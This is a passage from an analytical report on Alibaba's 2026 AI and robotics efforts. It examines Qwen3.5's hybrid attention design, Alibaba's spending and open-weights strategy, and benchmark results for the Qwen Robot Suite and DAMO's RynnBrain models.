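| Veo 3.1 (Google) | 6.9% |
| Recordings of real simulator runs | 60.4% |

The last row shows that even with a video of a correct run, the arm failed about 40% of the time, mostly because the software misjudged depth. With the simulator's exact depths, success rose to 98.1%. Seedance's 16.5% is therefore better compared with that row's 60.4% than with 100%, though it is still far behind. Seedance and Kling differ by about four attempts in 200, too few to rank them.

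Some general video models, including Seedance, Kling and Wan 2.7, did better than Nvidia's robot model, which produces the robot arm's commands directly. They had learned something useful about movement from ordinary video. But they rarely succeeded at tasks with several stages, such as opening a drawer and then taking something out, and Seedance completed none of these.

Zhao and colleagues had two AI models rate how physically plausible each video looked, and found essentially no correlation between these ratings and whether the arm completed the task. The video model with the highest rating, LTX 2.3, had the lowest success rate, at 3.9%. Arena's votes also come from people watching clips, so they don't show whether a robot could use the videos.

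*Ego2Act* (Irawan, Parlambang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models generate videos of human hands doing tasks. Each model received a first-person picture and a goal, such as packing a toothbrush and toothpaste into a travel case, but not the steps. Three people scored the videos for completing the task and for obeying physics. Seedance came first with 64.0, on a scale where a recording of a person doing the task correctly counts as 100.

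Irawan and colleagues also filmed people doing the tasks wrongly, and those recordings scored 73.4, well above Seedance. Seedance completed more of each task than these people did (67.8 against 59.6) but scored lower on physics (63.0 against 94.1), because a real person who forgets to open the case still can't push a toothbrush through the closed lid. The generated videos included errors of that kind, as well as objects that vanished or duplicated themselves.

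The test itself may account for some of the missing steps. People who succeeded typically needed about 20 seconds, while Seedance could make clips of at most 15 seconds. But the models also failed often on short tasks, and the hardest steps involved attaching one thing to another, where exact contact matters most.

Training on robot footage doesn't solve the problem by itself. Zhao and colleagues trained Wan 2.2, an open Alibaba video model, on recordings from the same simulator. Its videos looked more like real robot footage, but its success rate stayed between 4% and 5%. *H2R-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap across eleven models that had to turn videos of human hands into videos of robots doing the same task.

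Seedance is also far too slow to help a robot decide where to put its hand, since generating a video takes up to 60 seconds, according to TechNode. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists a price of $0.30 per second, so comparing ten possible movements in four-second clips would cost $12. Speed matters less if a developer uses the videos beforehand to train a robot, but then someone has to remove the clips with impossible physics.

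A robot developer also can't retrain Seedance to take motor commands as input, because ByteDance hasn't released the model's weights. To be useful for robots, a video generator would need to accept those commands, be trained on failures as well as successes, and model physical contact reliably. In June, Alibaba took a more direct approach with Qwen-RobotWorld, a world model made for robots.

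## Qwen3.5 and Alibaba's AI strategy

Alibaba released Qwen3.5, a new generation of its general AI models, on 16 February 2026, six days after RynnBrain. DAMO had built RynnBrain on the older Qwen3-VL. The first Qwen3.5 model was far too large for a robot, but smaller versions followed on 24 February and 2 March, according to Qwen's release notes.

The first open model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, is a mixture of experts with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token. Alibaba (2026) announced it as "also named" Qwen3.5-Plus, but Qwen uses that name on the model card for a hosted version on Alibaba's cloud, which accepts up to 1 million tokens by default and has built-in tools. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, more clearly describes the two as one open model and one proprietary one.

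### Hybrid attention

Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token use information from earlier ones. In ordinary, or full, attention, the model stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and compares each new token with all the stored keys. The memory used and the computation needed for each new token therefore grow with the length of the text or video.

Linear attention replaces the growing store with a table of fixed size. Qwen3.5 uses a kind called Gated DeltaNet, which updates the table S for each new token as follows:

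S_new = αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

Here k is the token's key and v is the value to store under it. The number α, between 0 and 1, makes old contents fade, and β sets how strongly the new value overwrites them. The part in brackets is the difference between v and the value the table now returns for k. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, looking up k after the update gives exactly v. Roughly, if a mug is on the shelf early in a text and in the sink later, the layer can replace the first location instead of adding the second to it.

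A fixed table can't hold every detail of a long input, so the Qwen team kept some full attention. The model has 60 layers in groups of four, three with linear attention and one with full attention. The model card gives enough detail to estimate the saving at its standard maximum of 262,144 tokens, with two bytes per number:

- The 15 full-attention layers store 30,720 bytes per token, or about 8 gigabytes in total.
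- If all 60 layers used full attention of the same kind, they would need about 32 gigabytes.
- The tables in the 45 linear layers need about 0.1 gigabytes, however long the input is.

The mixture of experts saves computation in a different part of the model. Each layer contains 512 small networks, called experts, but each token passes through only 11 of them. The model selects ten for that token and uses the eleventh for every token.

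The Qwen team had tried this kind of attention in 2025 in a smaller model, Qwen3-Next. The Kaitchup, a newsletter on running AI models cheaply, considered that model uncompetitive because it did worse than the much smaller Qwen3 32B. But the team had trained Qwen3-Next on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3, so the design may not have been the cause of the weak results. The newsletter concluded from Qwen3.5 that linear attention works at large scale.

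### What "19 times faster" means

Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, the team's own announcement, gives these ratios for decoding throughput, the number of tokens a system can write per second:

| Input length | Against Qwen3-Max | Against Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 32,000 tokens | 8.6 times | 3.5 times |
| 256,000 tokens | 19.0 times | 7.2 times |

Qwen3.5's throughput advantage over Qwen3-Max grows with the length of the input, as expected from linear attention. Throughput measures total output across all users, so one person would not necessarily get an answer 19 times sooner. Qwen3-Max also has more than a trillion parameters, so part of the gain comes from using a smaller model.

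The second comparison is more informative about the design. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 22 billion active parameters and Qwen3.5 has 17 billion, a difference that would make Qwen3.5 only about 1.3 times faster. Most of the remaining gain probably comes from the attention layers and from multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts more than one token at a time.

The ratios also leave out the time needed to read the input. A robot planner may take in minutes of video and write back a sentence and a few coordinates, so it would benefit less from faster output than a programming assistant that writes thousands of lines.

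### The 60% figure

Press reports differ on what Qwen3.5 reduced by 60% and which earlier model it was compared with. In the Reuters report *Alibaba unveils new Qwen3.5 model for ‘agentic AI era’*, Baptista wrote that the model was 60% cheaper to use than its "immediate predecessor", without naming it. Desmarais named Qwen2.5. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases flagship Qwen3.5 model ahead of Chinese New Year* (2026) reported a 60% cut in the memory needed to run the model, in a passage comparing it with Qwen3-Max.

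The last version is almost certainly right. At the same precision, a model with 397 billion parameters needs about 60% less memory for its weights than one with a trillion. Alibaba also names Qwen3-Max in its statement about lower deployment costs, though it gives no percentage. Qwen2.5 is an unlikely comparison because Qwen3 came out in between, in April 2025.

Using less memory lowers Alibaba's cost of running the model, but Alibaba sets the price to customers separately. It charged 0.8 yuan ($0.12) per million tokens for Qwen3.5-Plus, about one-eighteenth the price of Gemini 3 Pro, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.5-Plus, Undercutting Gemini 3 Pro on Cost* (2026).

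### A model that operates apps

The Qwen team trained Qwen3.5 on images and text together from an early stage, an approach it calls early fusion. It had built Qwen3-VL by adding vision to language models it had already trained. Qwen3.5 still has a separate vision encoder and produces only text, so early fusion affects the model's training more than its inputs and outputs.

After this pretraining, the team used reinforcement learning on a wide range of simulated tasks. The team credits most of the later improvement to the number and difficulty of those tasks. The aim was an agent that could take over jobs on a phone or computer by looking at a screenshot, choosing where to click or what to type, and checking the next screenshot, much as RynnBrain's planner checks a new picture of the table.

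On OSWorld-Verified, which tests tasks on a desktop computer, Qwen3.5 scored 62.2, compared with 38.1 for the largest Qwen3-VL and 66.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The gain on phone apps was much smaller, from 63.7 to 66.8 on AndroidWorld. The AI news site The Decoder ranked the model below GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in general reasoning and programming. Alibaba has since replaced Qwen3.5 as its flagship, first with Qwen3.8-Max in August and then with Qwen4-Max in September.

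### What a general model gives a robot

Qwen3.5 did better than RynnBrain on two tests that DAMO had used for its robot models, although robots were not the main purpose of its training:

| Benchmark | RynnBrain 30B-A3B | Largest Qwen3-VL | Qwen3.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERQA (questions about robot scenes) | 46.3 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 70.5 |
| RefSpatial-Bench (pointing to a described place) | 59.2 | 69.9 | 73.6 | 65.5 |

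DAMO and the Qwen team list the same scores for Gemini 3 Pro on both tests, so their results are probably comparable. Qwen3.5 has a large size advantage, with 13 times as many parameters as the largest RynnBrain, but even the older large Qwen3-VL scored higher than RynnBrain on both tests. On questions of this kind, a larger general model can outperform a smaller one trained specially on robot data.

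A general model therefore gives a robot developer many useful abilities from the start. It can recognise a mug, read the label on a packet, follow a loosely worded request, put the steps in a sensible order and give the coordinates of a place in an image.

Qwen3.5 has no output for motor movements, and its ordinary training doesn't cover how far a particular arm can reach or how wide its gripper opens. Operating an app is also more forgiving than handling objects. A button stays where it is while the model processes its next step, and a click in the right place nearly always works, whereas a robot hand can grip a wet glass in exactly the right place and still drop it.

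The model's size is another obstacle. Willison lists the download at 807 gigabytes, and Qwen's instructions call for running it across eight processors. A robot would have to send its pictures to a data centre and wait for the reply, which might be acceptable for planning but not for correcting a grip.

Longer inputs could help with memory. Alibaba advertises understanding of videos up to two hours long, but at that length a 262,144-token context allows only about 36 tokens per second of video, and the million-token version allows about 140. That is enough to follow the plot of a film, but perhaps not to find where someone put down a key an hour ago.

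Alibaba Cloud's announcement treats robotics as future work. Its closing section lists "embodied interfaces for real-world interaction" among the next steps, along with memory that lasts across sessions. The announcement doesn't mention RynnBrain.

### Spending on chips, cloud and models

In February 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called artificial general intelligence the company's "primary objective", as Fortune (2025) reported. The term usually means AI with roughly human-level intellectual abilities. Alibaba also promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten. By November 2025, management thought the 380 billion yuan figure might be "on the low side", according to an AI-generated summary of the earnings call by MarketBeat (2025).

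Alibaba calls its approach "full-stack AI". It designs chips through its subsidiary T-Head, installs them in its own data centres, trains the Qwen models, and sells computing and applications. Customers can buy at any level. For example, one company may rent processors to train its own model, while another may pay for each request to Qwen.

Two sets of results show how the plan was going in 2026. The June figures come from Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), and the September figures come from *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026), a Tencent News report on the November results.

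| Billions of yuan | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capital spending, whole company | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Cloud and chip revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| Growth in that revenue over a year | 45% | 53% |
| Revenue from AI-related cloud products | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Adjusted operating profit, cloud and chips | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Adjusted operating loss, AI labs and apps | 13.9 | 10.5 |
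| Free cash flow, whole company | −44.7 | −34.5 |

Spread evenly over three years, 380 billion yuan would be about 32 billion a quarter. Alibaba spent well above that rate in both quarters, although its capital spending also covers other things. The cloud business is growing quickly and makes a profit, but the model labs and apps lose more than it earns, partly because Alibaba has to supply computing time for each additional user of the Qwen app.

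In August, Alibaba raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares and said all the money would go into AI. Wu told investors in November that spending would peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and that he expected cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. He also said Alibaba might lower its long-term computing targets because rules on computing power were changing around the world. 饶 reports that Wu expected new export controls to affect the following year's products and forecast cloud growth of 30% to 45%.

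Alibaba's own chips reduce that risk somewhat. More than 650 outside customers, including autonomous-driving companies, had used T-Head's Zhenwu processors through Alibaba Cloud by August. T-Head plans to start selling its next processor, the V900, in early 2027.

### Why give the weights away?

Releasing open weights can bring Alibaba cloud customers because users still need hardware to run the model. A business can run Qwen3.5 on its own eight-processor server and hire staff to maintain it, or it can send requests to Alibaba's cloud service. On the download page, the Qwen team recommends the cloud service to anyone who doesn't want to maintain a server. Only that service comes with the longer default input limit and built-in tools.

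Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026 and published the weights of all 2.4 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they would fill about 4.8 terabytes of memory, far more than most companies own. In the same month, Alibaba began renting out a cluster of Zhenwu chips designed to run models of more than 2 trillion parameters.

Customers can run the free model on another cloud, which is a weakness of the strategy. NVIDIA offered Qwen3.5 on its own servers, and Microsoft lists the text-only version in its Azure catalogue as *FW Qwen3.5 397B A17B*. Alibaba earns nothing directly when developers use the model there, but it may still gain from their familiarity with Qwen. In China, where Alibaba had the largest share of the AI cloud market in 2025, a new Qwen user is more likely to become its customer.

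The revenue Alibaba gains from open weights is hard to establish. Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) reports that Qwen models had passed 1 billion downloads on Hugging Face by 21 January 2026, but that figure doesn't measure sales. AI-related products brought in 30% of the cloud business's external revenue in the March quarter of 2026, according to Alibaba (2026). AI revenue also comes from customers who rent processors to train other models, so an increase doesn't prove that open weights caused the growth.

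ByteDance, which kept Seedance 2.0 and Doubao 2.0 closed, already had an audience. Baptista reported that Doubao had nearly 200 million users at the time.

Alibaba was also trying to build that kind of audience. A giveaway of food and drink coupons in February increased the Qwen app's active users sevenfold, and Alibaba counted 300 million monthly users across its consumer Qwen services that month. Its strategy was to attract both app users and developers, which meant paying for both.

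### Was robotics part of the plan?

In theory, robotics fits the full-stack strategy well. Alibaba Cloud can rent robot companies the processors they need to train models, storage for video and simulators for training robots. An open robot model could attract these companies the way an open language model could. Alibaba had also invested in X Square Robot, and Justin Lin had set up the Qwen team's robotics group in October 2025.

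Alibaba's leaders gave robots much less attention when they explained the strategy to investors. The strategic update in the company's March 2026 results, released five weeks after RynnBrain, covers Qwen3.5, the Qwen app, chips and cloud services, but not RynnBrain or robots. In the August results, two months after the Qwen team released its own robot models, Wu praised the company's new "language, coding, video, audio, image and music models" but did not mention the robot models.

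The pattern continued in November. *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026), a Beijing News report, quotes Wu listing upgrades to chips, computing clusters, cloud infrastructure, models and agents. In that quarter's results, Alibaba instead named embodied AI companies among the cloud customers whose use was growing, alongside internet, car, finance and biotechnology companies.

That is the closest the results come to reporting robotics revenue. Alibaba's breakdown by business has no separate line for robotics, and a robot company that rents processors from Alibaba may be training a rival's model. Its payments would show that Alibaba profits from the robot boom, but they would be little evidence of demand for RynnBrain.

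If Alibaba regarded robotics as central in 2026, it would probably have mentioned it at least once among the new models in its results announcement. But it could consider robots important in the long run and still see no reason to discuss them with shareholders yet. Results announcements concentrate on businesses that already earn or lose large sums, and a young research project would rarely qualify.

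The alternative view is that RynnBrain was a research release from a separate institute, which the press made part of a larger story because the timing fit. DAMO's choices support this view. It published a long technical report and a benchmark, announced no customers, and left out the model that moves the arm. It had also been working on the same questions since RynnEC, which came out two months before Lin's announcement.

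Alibaba's two robotics groups are also evidence against a single plan. Both relied on Qwen models, but each developed its own models for robots. Large companies sometimes run competing teams on purpose, so the duplication might have been deliberate. Even then, it would suggest that Alibaba was still trying out approaches in early 2026 and had not settled on a product.

On balance, the research explanation fits RynnBrain better, and robotics looks like a side branch of Alibaba's AI strategy in February 2026. RynnBrain had a technical link to Qwen, but any robotics laboratory could have downloaded Qwen3-VL, as Nvidia did.

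Alibaba reorganised its AI work soon afterwards, in the June quarter. It combined the cloud business with T-Head, and moved its AI model labs, the Qwen app and QwenWork, its agent for office work, into a new division called AI Labs and Applications. It wanted to connect model research more closely with products. Alibaba doesn't mention DAMO in its description of the new division, so the change may have affected the Qwen robotics group more than the makers of RynnBrain.

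Lin has since left his post as Qwen's technology lead. The small robotics project he started continued without him, and the Qwen team released its first robot models in the same quarter as the reorganisation.

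## The Qwen robot models of June 2026

On 16 June 2026, four months after RynnBrain, Alibaba's Tongyi Lab released the Qwen Robot Suite, a set of three models. One plans a route through a space, another moves a robot's arms, and the third generates video of what an action will do. Chen describes them as connected layers of one system, in which a robot can preview a scene before it acts. The technical reports present them more separately. Each model builds on a different generation of Qwen, and the main experiments test them one at a time.

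| Model | Qwen model inside | Input | Output | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotNav | Qwen3-VL | Camera pictures and an instruction | Eight points along a path | 15.6 million samples |
| Qwen-RobotManip | Qwen3.5-4B | Camera pictures, the robot's state and an instruction | A short run of arm movements | About 38,100 hours |
| Qwen-RobotWorld | Qwen2.5-VL | A picture and an instruction | Video | 8.6 million described videos |

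### One navigation model for five tasks

Qwen-RobotNav follows written directions, goes to a given point, searches for an object, follows a person, and plans a path for a car. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes a small network, added to Qwen3-VL, that produces eight waypoints, each with a position on the ground and a heading. RynnBrain-Nav instead chooses one of four fixed moves at a time.

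These tasks need different kinds of memory. A robot following directions may have to recall a doorway it passed a minute ago, while a robot following a person mostly needs the last few frames in detail. A user or a planning model can therefore set how many visual tokens RobotNav spends and how strongly it favours recent frames. If there are T frames, numbered from 0, frame t gets the weight

w = exp(γt ÷ (T − 1))

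At γ = 2, the newest frame has about 7.4 times the weight of the oldest. If one camera supplies 32 frames and they share 3,072 tokens, with a minimum of 4 per frame, the newest frame gets about 215 tokens and the oldest about 33. The Qwen team varied these settings randomly during training so that one model would work with many of them.

The training data includes 5.63 million samples for following directions, 3.2 million for driving, 2 million for object search, 1.49 million for following people, and 0.98 million for reaching a point. The remaining 15% or so are mostly questions about pictures and routes, which help the model keep its general understanding of scenes. The driving samples include the same drive several times with different hints, so their number overstates the variety of routes.

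For object search, the team trained RobotNav on generated routes that explore corridors and turn back at dead ends. The team avoided shortest paths because a robot can't follow one without knowing where the object is. RobotNav found objects more often than most rivals as a result, but often took longer routes.

The team's results for written directions leave out RynnBrain. However, DAMO used the same two benchmarks, R2R and RxR, and both teams list identical R2R scores for the rival StreamVLN, so their results should be comparable. These are the figures with a single camera:

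| Measure | RynnBrain-Nav 8B | Qwen-RobotNav 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| R2R: came close to the goal | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| R2R: stopped at the goal | 58.6% | 65.7% |
| R2R: success adjusted for route length | 49.6 | 59.6 |
| RxR: stopped at the goal | 56.1% | 73.4% |

On R2R, the two models came close to the goal almost equally often, but RobotNav stopped there more often. Its lead was much larger on RxR, probably in part because it was trained on 4.14 million samples from that benchmark's training routes. With four cameras, RobotNav reached 72.1% on R2R and 76.5% on RxR.

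The driving results are harder to interpret. The 4B version scored 91.4 on NAVSIM, a test of short driving plans on which human drivers score 94.8, but the team had given it the car's true path over the previous three frames. Without that path it scored 79.5, lower than most of the driving models in the comparison. A real car would also have this information, so providing it is realistic, but much of the score came from continuing the car's existing motion.

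AlpaSim is a harder test because the simulated car's earlier mistakes affect the situations it faces later. RobotNav had no training in this simulator. Its 8B version left the road in 27% of 920 scenarios and scored 0.17, compared with 0.72 for the larger version of Alpamayo-R1, Nvidia's driving model.

The team also connected RobotNav to the general model Qwen3.6-Plus, which acts as a planner for questions that a robot can answer only by exploring a building. The planner requests one search at a time. Separate software keeps a notebook of the rooms searched and the guesses ruled out, with references to stored pictures. An entry might record that the kitchen had no mug but that a shelf in the corridor is still worth checking. The notebook is closer to a lasting memory than anything in RynnBrain, although it is not part of the navigation model.

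On HM-EQA, a benchmark of such questions, the combined system answered 76.7% correctly, compared with 69.2% for the best earlier method, and needed 77% fewer steps. Another earlier method, Graph-EQA, needed nearly as few steps but answered only 63.5% correctly.

### A common format for different robots

Qwen-RobotManip is a vision-language-action model, so it controls a robot's arms directly. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that recordings from different robots represent the same movement with different numbers, so adding more recordings can hinder a model instead of improving it.

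The team's answer is a list of 80 numbers for the robot's state and another 80 for its next action. In the state list, each of two arms has 29 places:

- 7 for the joints of the arm
- 9 for the position and orientation of the gripper
- 1 for how far the gripper is open
- 12 for finger joints, if the robot has a hand

The other 22 places are spare and can hold values such as the speed of a wheeled base. A single seven-joint arm with a gripper fills 17 places and leaves 63 at zero. Training ignores the empty places, so the model doesn't learn to predict zeros for an arm that isn't there.

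A common list helps only if its numbers mean the same thing for every robot. Suppose two robots each push a cup 10 centimetres to the right in the camera's view, and each measures movement forward, left and up from its own base. The robot facing away from the camera records (0, −10, 0), while the one facing right records (10, 0, 0). If the movement is measured from the camera instead, with the first number giving the distance to the right, both pushes are (10, 0, 0).

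RobotManip makes this conversion for the displacement d and the rotation Q of the gripper:

d_camera = R d  
Q_camera = R Q Rᵀ

R is the rotation from the gripper's axes to the camera's axes, and Rᵀ reverses it. Movements that look alike in the picture now have similar numbers, so a model that works from pictures can learn them more easily. But someone has to measure the camera's position relative to the arm. For recordings without that measurement, the model uses movements relative to the robot's base instead.

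Yuan and colleagues tested the format on physical robots. They trained the model on 6,000 demonstrations from one two-armed robot, CobotMagic, and only 130 from another, made by ARX. They then gave the ARX robot four tasks for which it had no demonstrations, with 10 attempts at each:

| Version | Successes in 40 attempts |
|---|---:|
| Full format | 22 |
| Common list, without camera-relative movement | 5 |
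| Neither | 3 |

The gap is far too large to be due to chance, and it suggests that the format lets one robot use skills recorded on another. The effect has limits. In a simulator, the team trained the model on one kind of robot and tested it on three others with no further training. It completed 42.9% of tasks on the most similar robot but only 5.9% on the least similar, and averaged 23.9% across all three.

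Yuan and colleagues call that average a 3.2-fold improvement over the 7.5% scored by Physical Intelligence's π0.5. But π0.5 scored 9.2% when it controlled the joints directly, and the improvement over that score is 2.6-fold.

### Where the 38,100 hours came from

Most of the training hours come from first-person videos of human hands, which the team edited to replace the hands with robot arms.

| Source | Hours | Share |
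|---|---:|---:|
| Robot recordings, physical and simulated | 11,420 | 30% |
| Videos of human hands | 1,933 | 5% |
| The same videos, redrawn with robot arms | 24,808 | 65% |

The conversion has four main steps:

1. Software finds the thumb and fingertips in each frame. It places the gripper halfway between the thumb and a point near the index and middle fingertips, and uses the distance between them as the gripper's opening.
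2. It removes the person's arm from the video and fills in the background.
3. It looks for a position for the robot's base from which the arm can reach as much of the movement as possible.
4. It draws a simulated arm into the picture and hides the parts that should be behind an object.

The team did this for 15 two-armed robots, so the 24,808 hours repeat the same 1,933 hours of activity about 13 times. More than 3,600 hours of the robot recordings came from a simulator. Physical robots therefore account for only about a fifth of the total.

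The redrawn videos helped, but not in proportion to their number. In a smaller training experiment, the model completed 54.7% of tasks on a hard simulator test when trained on robot data alone, 55.0% when trained on robot data plus unaltered videos of hands, and 58.7% when the redrawn videos replaced the unaltered ones.

The hours all came from openly available datasets, which makes the approach cheaper to copy than one that needs a fleet of robots. But the team also trained the model on about 28 million picture-and-text samples, some proprietary. Leaving the picture-and-text samples out of pretraining lowered the score on the same hard test from 62.6% to 54.4%. A laboratory that used only public data would probably get a somewhat weaker model.

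### How well the arm model works

Yuan and colleagues show that some common robot benchmarks barely measure the value of robot pretraining. On LIBERO, a widely used simulator test, RobotManip succeeded in 99.1% of attempts, and a version without that pretraining succeeded in 98.2%. Both had trained on scenes much like those in the test.

The models' results differed when the team fine-tuned them only on tidy scenes and tested them with clutter, odd lighting and tables of different heights. RobotManip completed 62.6% of these tasks, compared with 47.9% for π0.5 and 22.6% for the version without pretraining.

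The team also ran three sets of tests on physical arms:

| Test | Attempts | RobotManip | π0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven tasks from the training demonstrations | 35 | 31 | 15 |
| Four tasks with new objects, clutter or flashing light | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Five tasks with 20 to 50 demonstrations each | 50 | 12 | 6 |

The last row counts attempts in which the robot completed the final step. For the tests in the first two rows, the team had recorded 22.9 hours of demonstrations on the same type of robot. A company trying the model on a new machine would probably start with much less data, and its results might look more like the last row. No model managed to insert a screw.

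RobotManip also took first place in one track of RoboChallenge, a 30-task contest on physical robots. The team advertises a "20% relative improvement" over the previous leader, DM0, which is a rise from 37% to 45%. RobotManip never succeeded on eight of the tasks, including opening a drawer, which DM0 did nine times out of ten.

A second version of the model also receives some of its recent pictures, states and movements. This raised the score on the cluttered simulator test from 62.6% to 69.4%. Yuan and colleagues regard this history as a clue to how the particular robot moves rather than a memory of events. The robot tends to hesitate at the start of a task, when there is no history yet.

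In the team's set-up, RobotManip runs on a remote server and communicates with the robot over Wi-Fi. It prepares the next movements while the arm carries out the current ones, which hides the delay. The team acknowledges that the system still isn't suited to tasks that need reactions within a second.

### A world model controlled by sentences

Qwen-RobotWorld takes a picture and an instruction, such as putting a red cup on a shelf, and generates a video of it happening. *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) describes this as predicting the next state s from the current state and an action a:

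s_next = f(s, a)

The state is what the camera shows, and the action is a sentence. Qwen2.5-VL interprets the sentence, and a 20-billion-parameter diffusion transformer generates the frames. ByteDance used the same general design for Seedance 1.5 pro.

One model can cover more than 20 robot bodies because its instructions are sentences, and an instruction to grasp a cup applies equally to a gripper and a humanoid hand. About 70% of the training videos show robots, human hands, vehicles or movement through buildings, and the rest are general videos.

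Like a Seedance prompt, a sentence describing a robot's action leaves out details that can determine whether the action works. RobotWorld's input shows the gripper's starting position but doesn't include the motor commands that set where the gripper will close.

The training descriptions create a further problem. Each robot video has a short description and a long one, and the team used the two equally often. The long ones include the physical outcome, such as where an object ended up. With these, the model learned to illustrate a result it was given, which is poor training for predicting whether a plan will fail.

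RobotWorld has another mode that does use an exact robot movement. It takes a video of a person with the hands masked out and a simulation of a robot making the same motion, and produces a realistic video of the robot doing the task. Because the original video already shows what happened to the objects, this mode is more useful for making training videos than for testing an untried movement.

RobotWorld came first on EWMBench, which compares generated robot videos with recordings. The total is the sum of eight scores, five of which appear here:

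| Score | RobotWorld | LVP | Sora 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total | 4.60 | 4.05 | 3.89 |
| Shape of the movement | 0.566 | 0.425 | 0.281 |
| Speed and acceleration | 0.343 | 0.043 | 0.349 |
| Path and timing together | 0.671 | 0.623 | 0.275 |
| Consistency of the scene | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.853 |
| Logical order of actions | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.947 |

More than half of RobotWorld's lead over LVP, the runner-up, comes from speed and acceleration, where OpenAI's Sora 2 scored slightly higher than both. The benchmark also has only 21 samples, so a model that failed one would score 0.952, which is LVP's score for logic.

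RobotWorld also ranked first on DreamGen Bench. It was third on WorldModelBench, behind Google's Veo 3 and Alibaba's general video model, Wan 2.6. On PBench it beat Nvidia's Cosmos by only 0.804 to 0.802. Qwen2.5-VL, which interprets RobotWorld's instructions, also did some of the grading on DreamGen Bench and PBench. That may have favoured RobotWorld, though there is no way to tell by how much.

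All four benchmarks grade the videos. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that a world model is valuable to robotics only if it improves how a robot behaves. Zhao and colleagues had already found in *Dream.exe* that ratings of a video's physical plausibility did not predict whether a robot arm could complete the task. The Qwen team proposes using RobotWorld to create training data, test action models and guide planning, but its experiments don't show a robot performing better because of the model.

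### Complements or parallel efforts

Chen used the phrase "first suite" in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post. It is defensible if a suite must include navigation, arm control and a world model in one release. But DAMO's robot models came earlier, and the suite may not have been the Qwen team's first work of this kind, since *Robostral Navigate* (2026) cites a May paper on an action model called Qwen-VLA.

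By June, Alibaba's two units had models for most of the same jobs:

| Job | DAMO Academy | Qwen team |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | RynnBrain-Plan | Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model |
| Navigation | RynnBrain-Nav | Qwen-RobotNav |
| Arm movement | RynnBrain-VLA | Qwen-RobotManip |
| Predicting a scene | WorldVLA, RynnVLA-002 | Qwen-RobotWorld |

The models could complement each other in principle. RynnBrain is good at marking an exact place in a picture, and RobotManip needs something to break a long job into steps. But RobotManip's standard instruction is just a sentence, with no obvious place for the coordinates that RynnBrain's planner uses to tell identical objects apart. A developer could retrain RobotManip to accept coordinates, as DAMO did with its own action model.

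The technical choices suggest that the Qwen team and DAMO worked in parallel. The Qwen team used its own general model as the planner for RobotNav. It also built a new navigation model on Qwen3-VL, the same starting point as RynnBrain-Nav, but did not compare the two in its main results. The timing also fits, since Justin Lin, a core contributor to RobotManip, announced the Qwen robotics group in October 2025, four months before DAMO released RynnBrain.

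A third Alibaba unit, the map business Amap, was working on navigation at the same time. *ABot-N0* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents its model, which the Qwen team did include in its comparisons. With several cameras, RobotNav-8B beat ABot-N0 on R2R by 72.1% to 66.4%, but ABot-N0 was more successful at following a person, by 86.9% to 78.6%. Outside developers therefore have to choose between overlapping models from the same company.

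The terms of release also differ. DAMO published RynnBrain's main models under Apache 2.0. Yuan and colleagues write that they release RobotManip both with and without the history input. The RobotManip and RobotNav reports link to code repositories, while the RobotWorld report's title page links only to a blog post. A repository can contain code without weights, so the RobotNav link alone does not show that the model's weights are open.

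### Pilots, customers and Robbyant

Alibaba told Chen that selected Alibaba Cloud business customers were already testing the suite when it launched. The company did not name them in that report. Such tests can range from laboratory trials to robots working in a warehouse, so the announcement shows customer interest but not that the models were ready for regular use.

The arrangement suits Alibaba's cloud business, because a robot that runs RobotManip on a remote server needs server time for as long as it works, whereas a robot with its own copy of a model may need none. RobotNav can run either way. On a Unitree Go2 robot dog, the 4B version averaged 204 milliseconds per prediction on an onboard Nvidia computer and 196 milliseconds on a server. The onboard computer's timing was steadier, which matters when the robot is following someone.

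Alibaba's November remark about growing cloud use by embodied AI companies doesn't settle whether any of them had adopted the suite.

The open action model LingBot-VLA does the same kind of work as RobotManip and came out before both RynnBrain and the Qwen suite. Its developer, Robbyant, is a robotics subsidiary of Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay. Alibaba owns about a third of Ant and can benefit from Robbyant's success through that stake, but it does not control Ant, so Robbyant's models and customers don't count as Alibaba's.

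## RynnBrain 1.1 and its rivals from July to December 2026

DAMO released RynnBrain 1.1 in July 2026, a month after the Qwen team's robot suite. It is built on Qwen3.5 instead of Qwen3-VL and comes in 2B, 9B and 122B-A10B sizes. The largest is a mixture of experts with 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active for each token. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 244 gigabytes, so most robots would have to access it over a network.

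Li and colleagues kept most of February's method, including the loss, the scale from 0 to 1,000 and the use of earlier video frames as memory. Their main changes bring the model's answers closer to what a robot arm needs. They also built a new version of the action model, RynnBrain-VLA. The paper's Hugging Face page links to three models, matching the three base sizes, so the team apparently held back the action model again.

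### Contact points and 3D boxes

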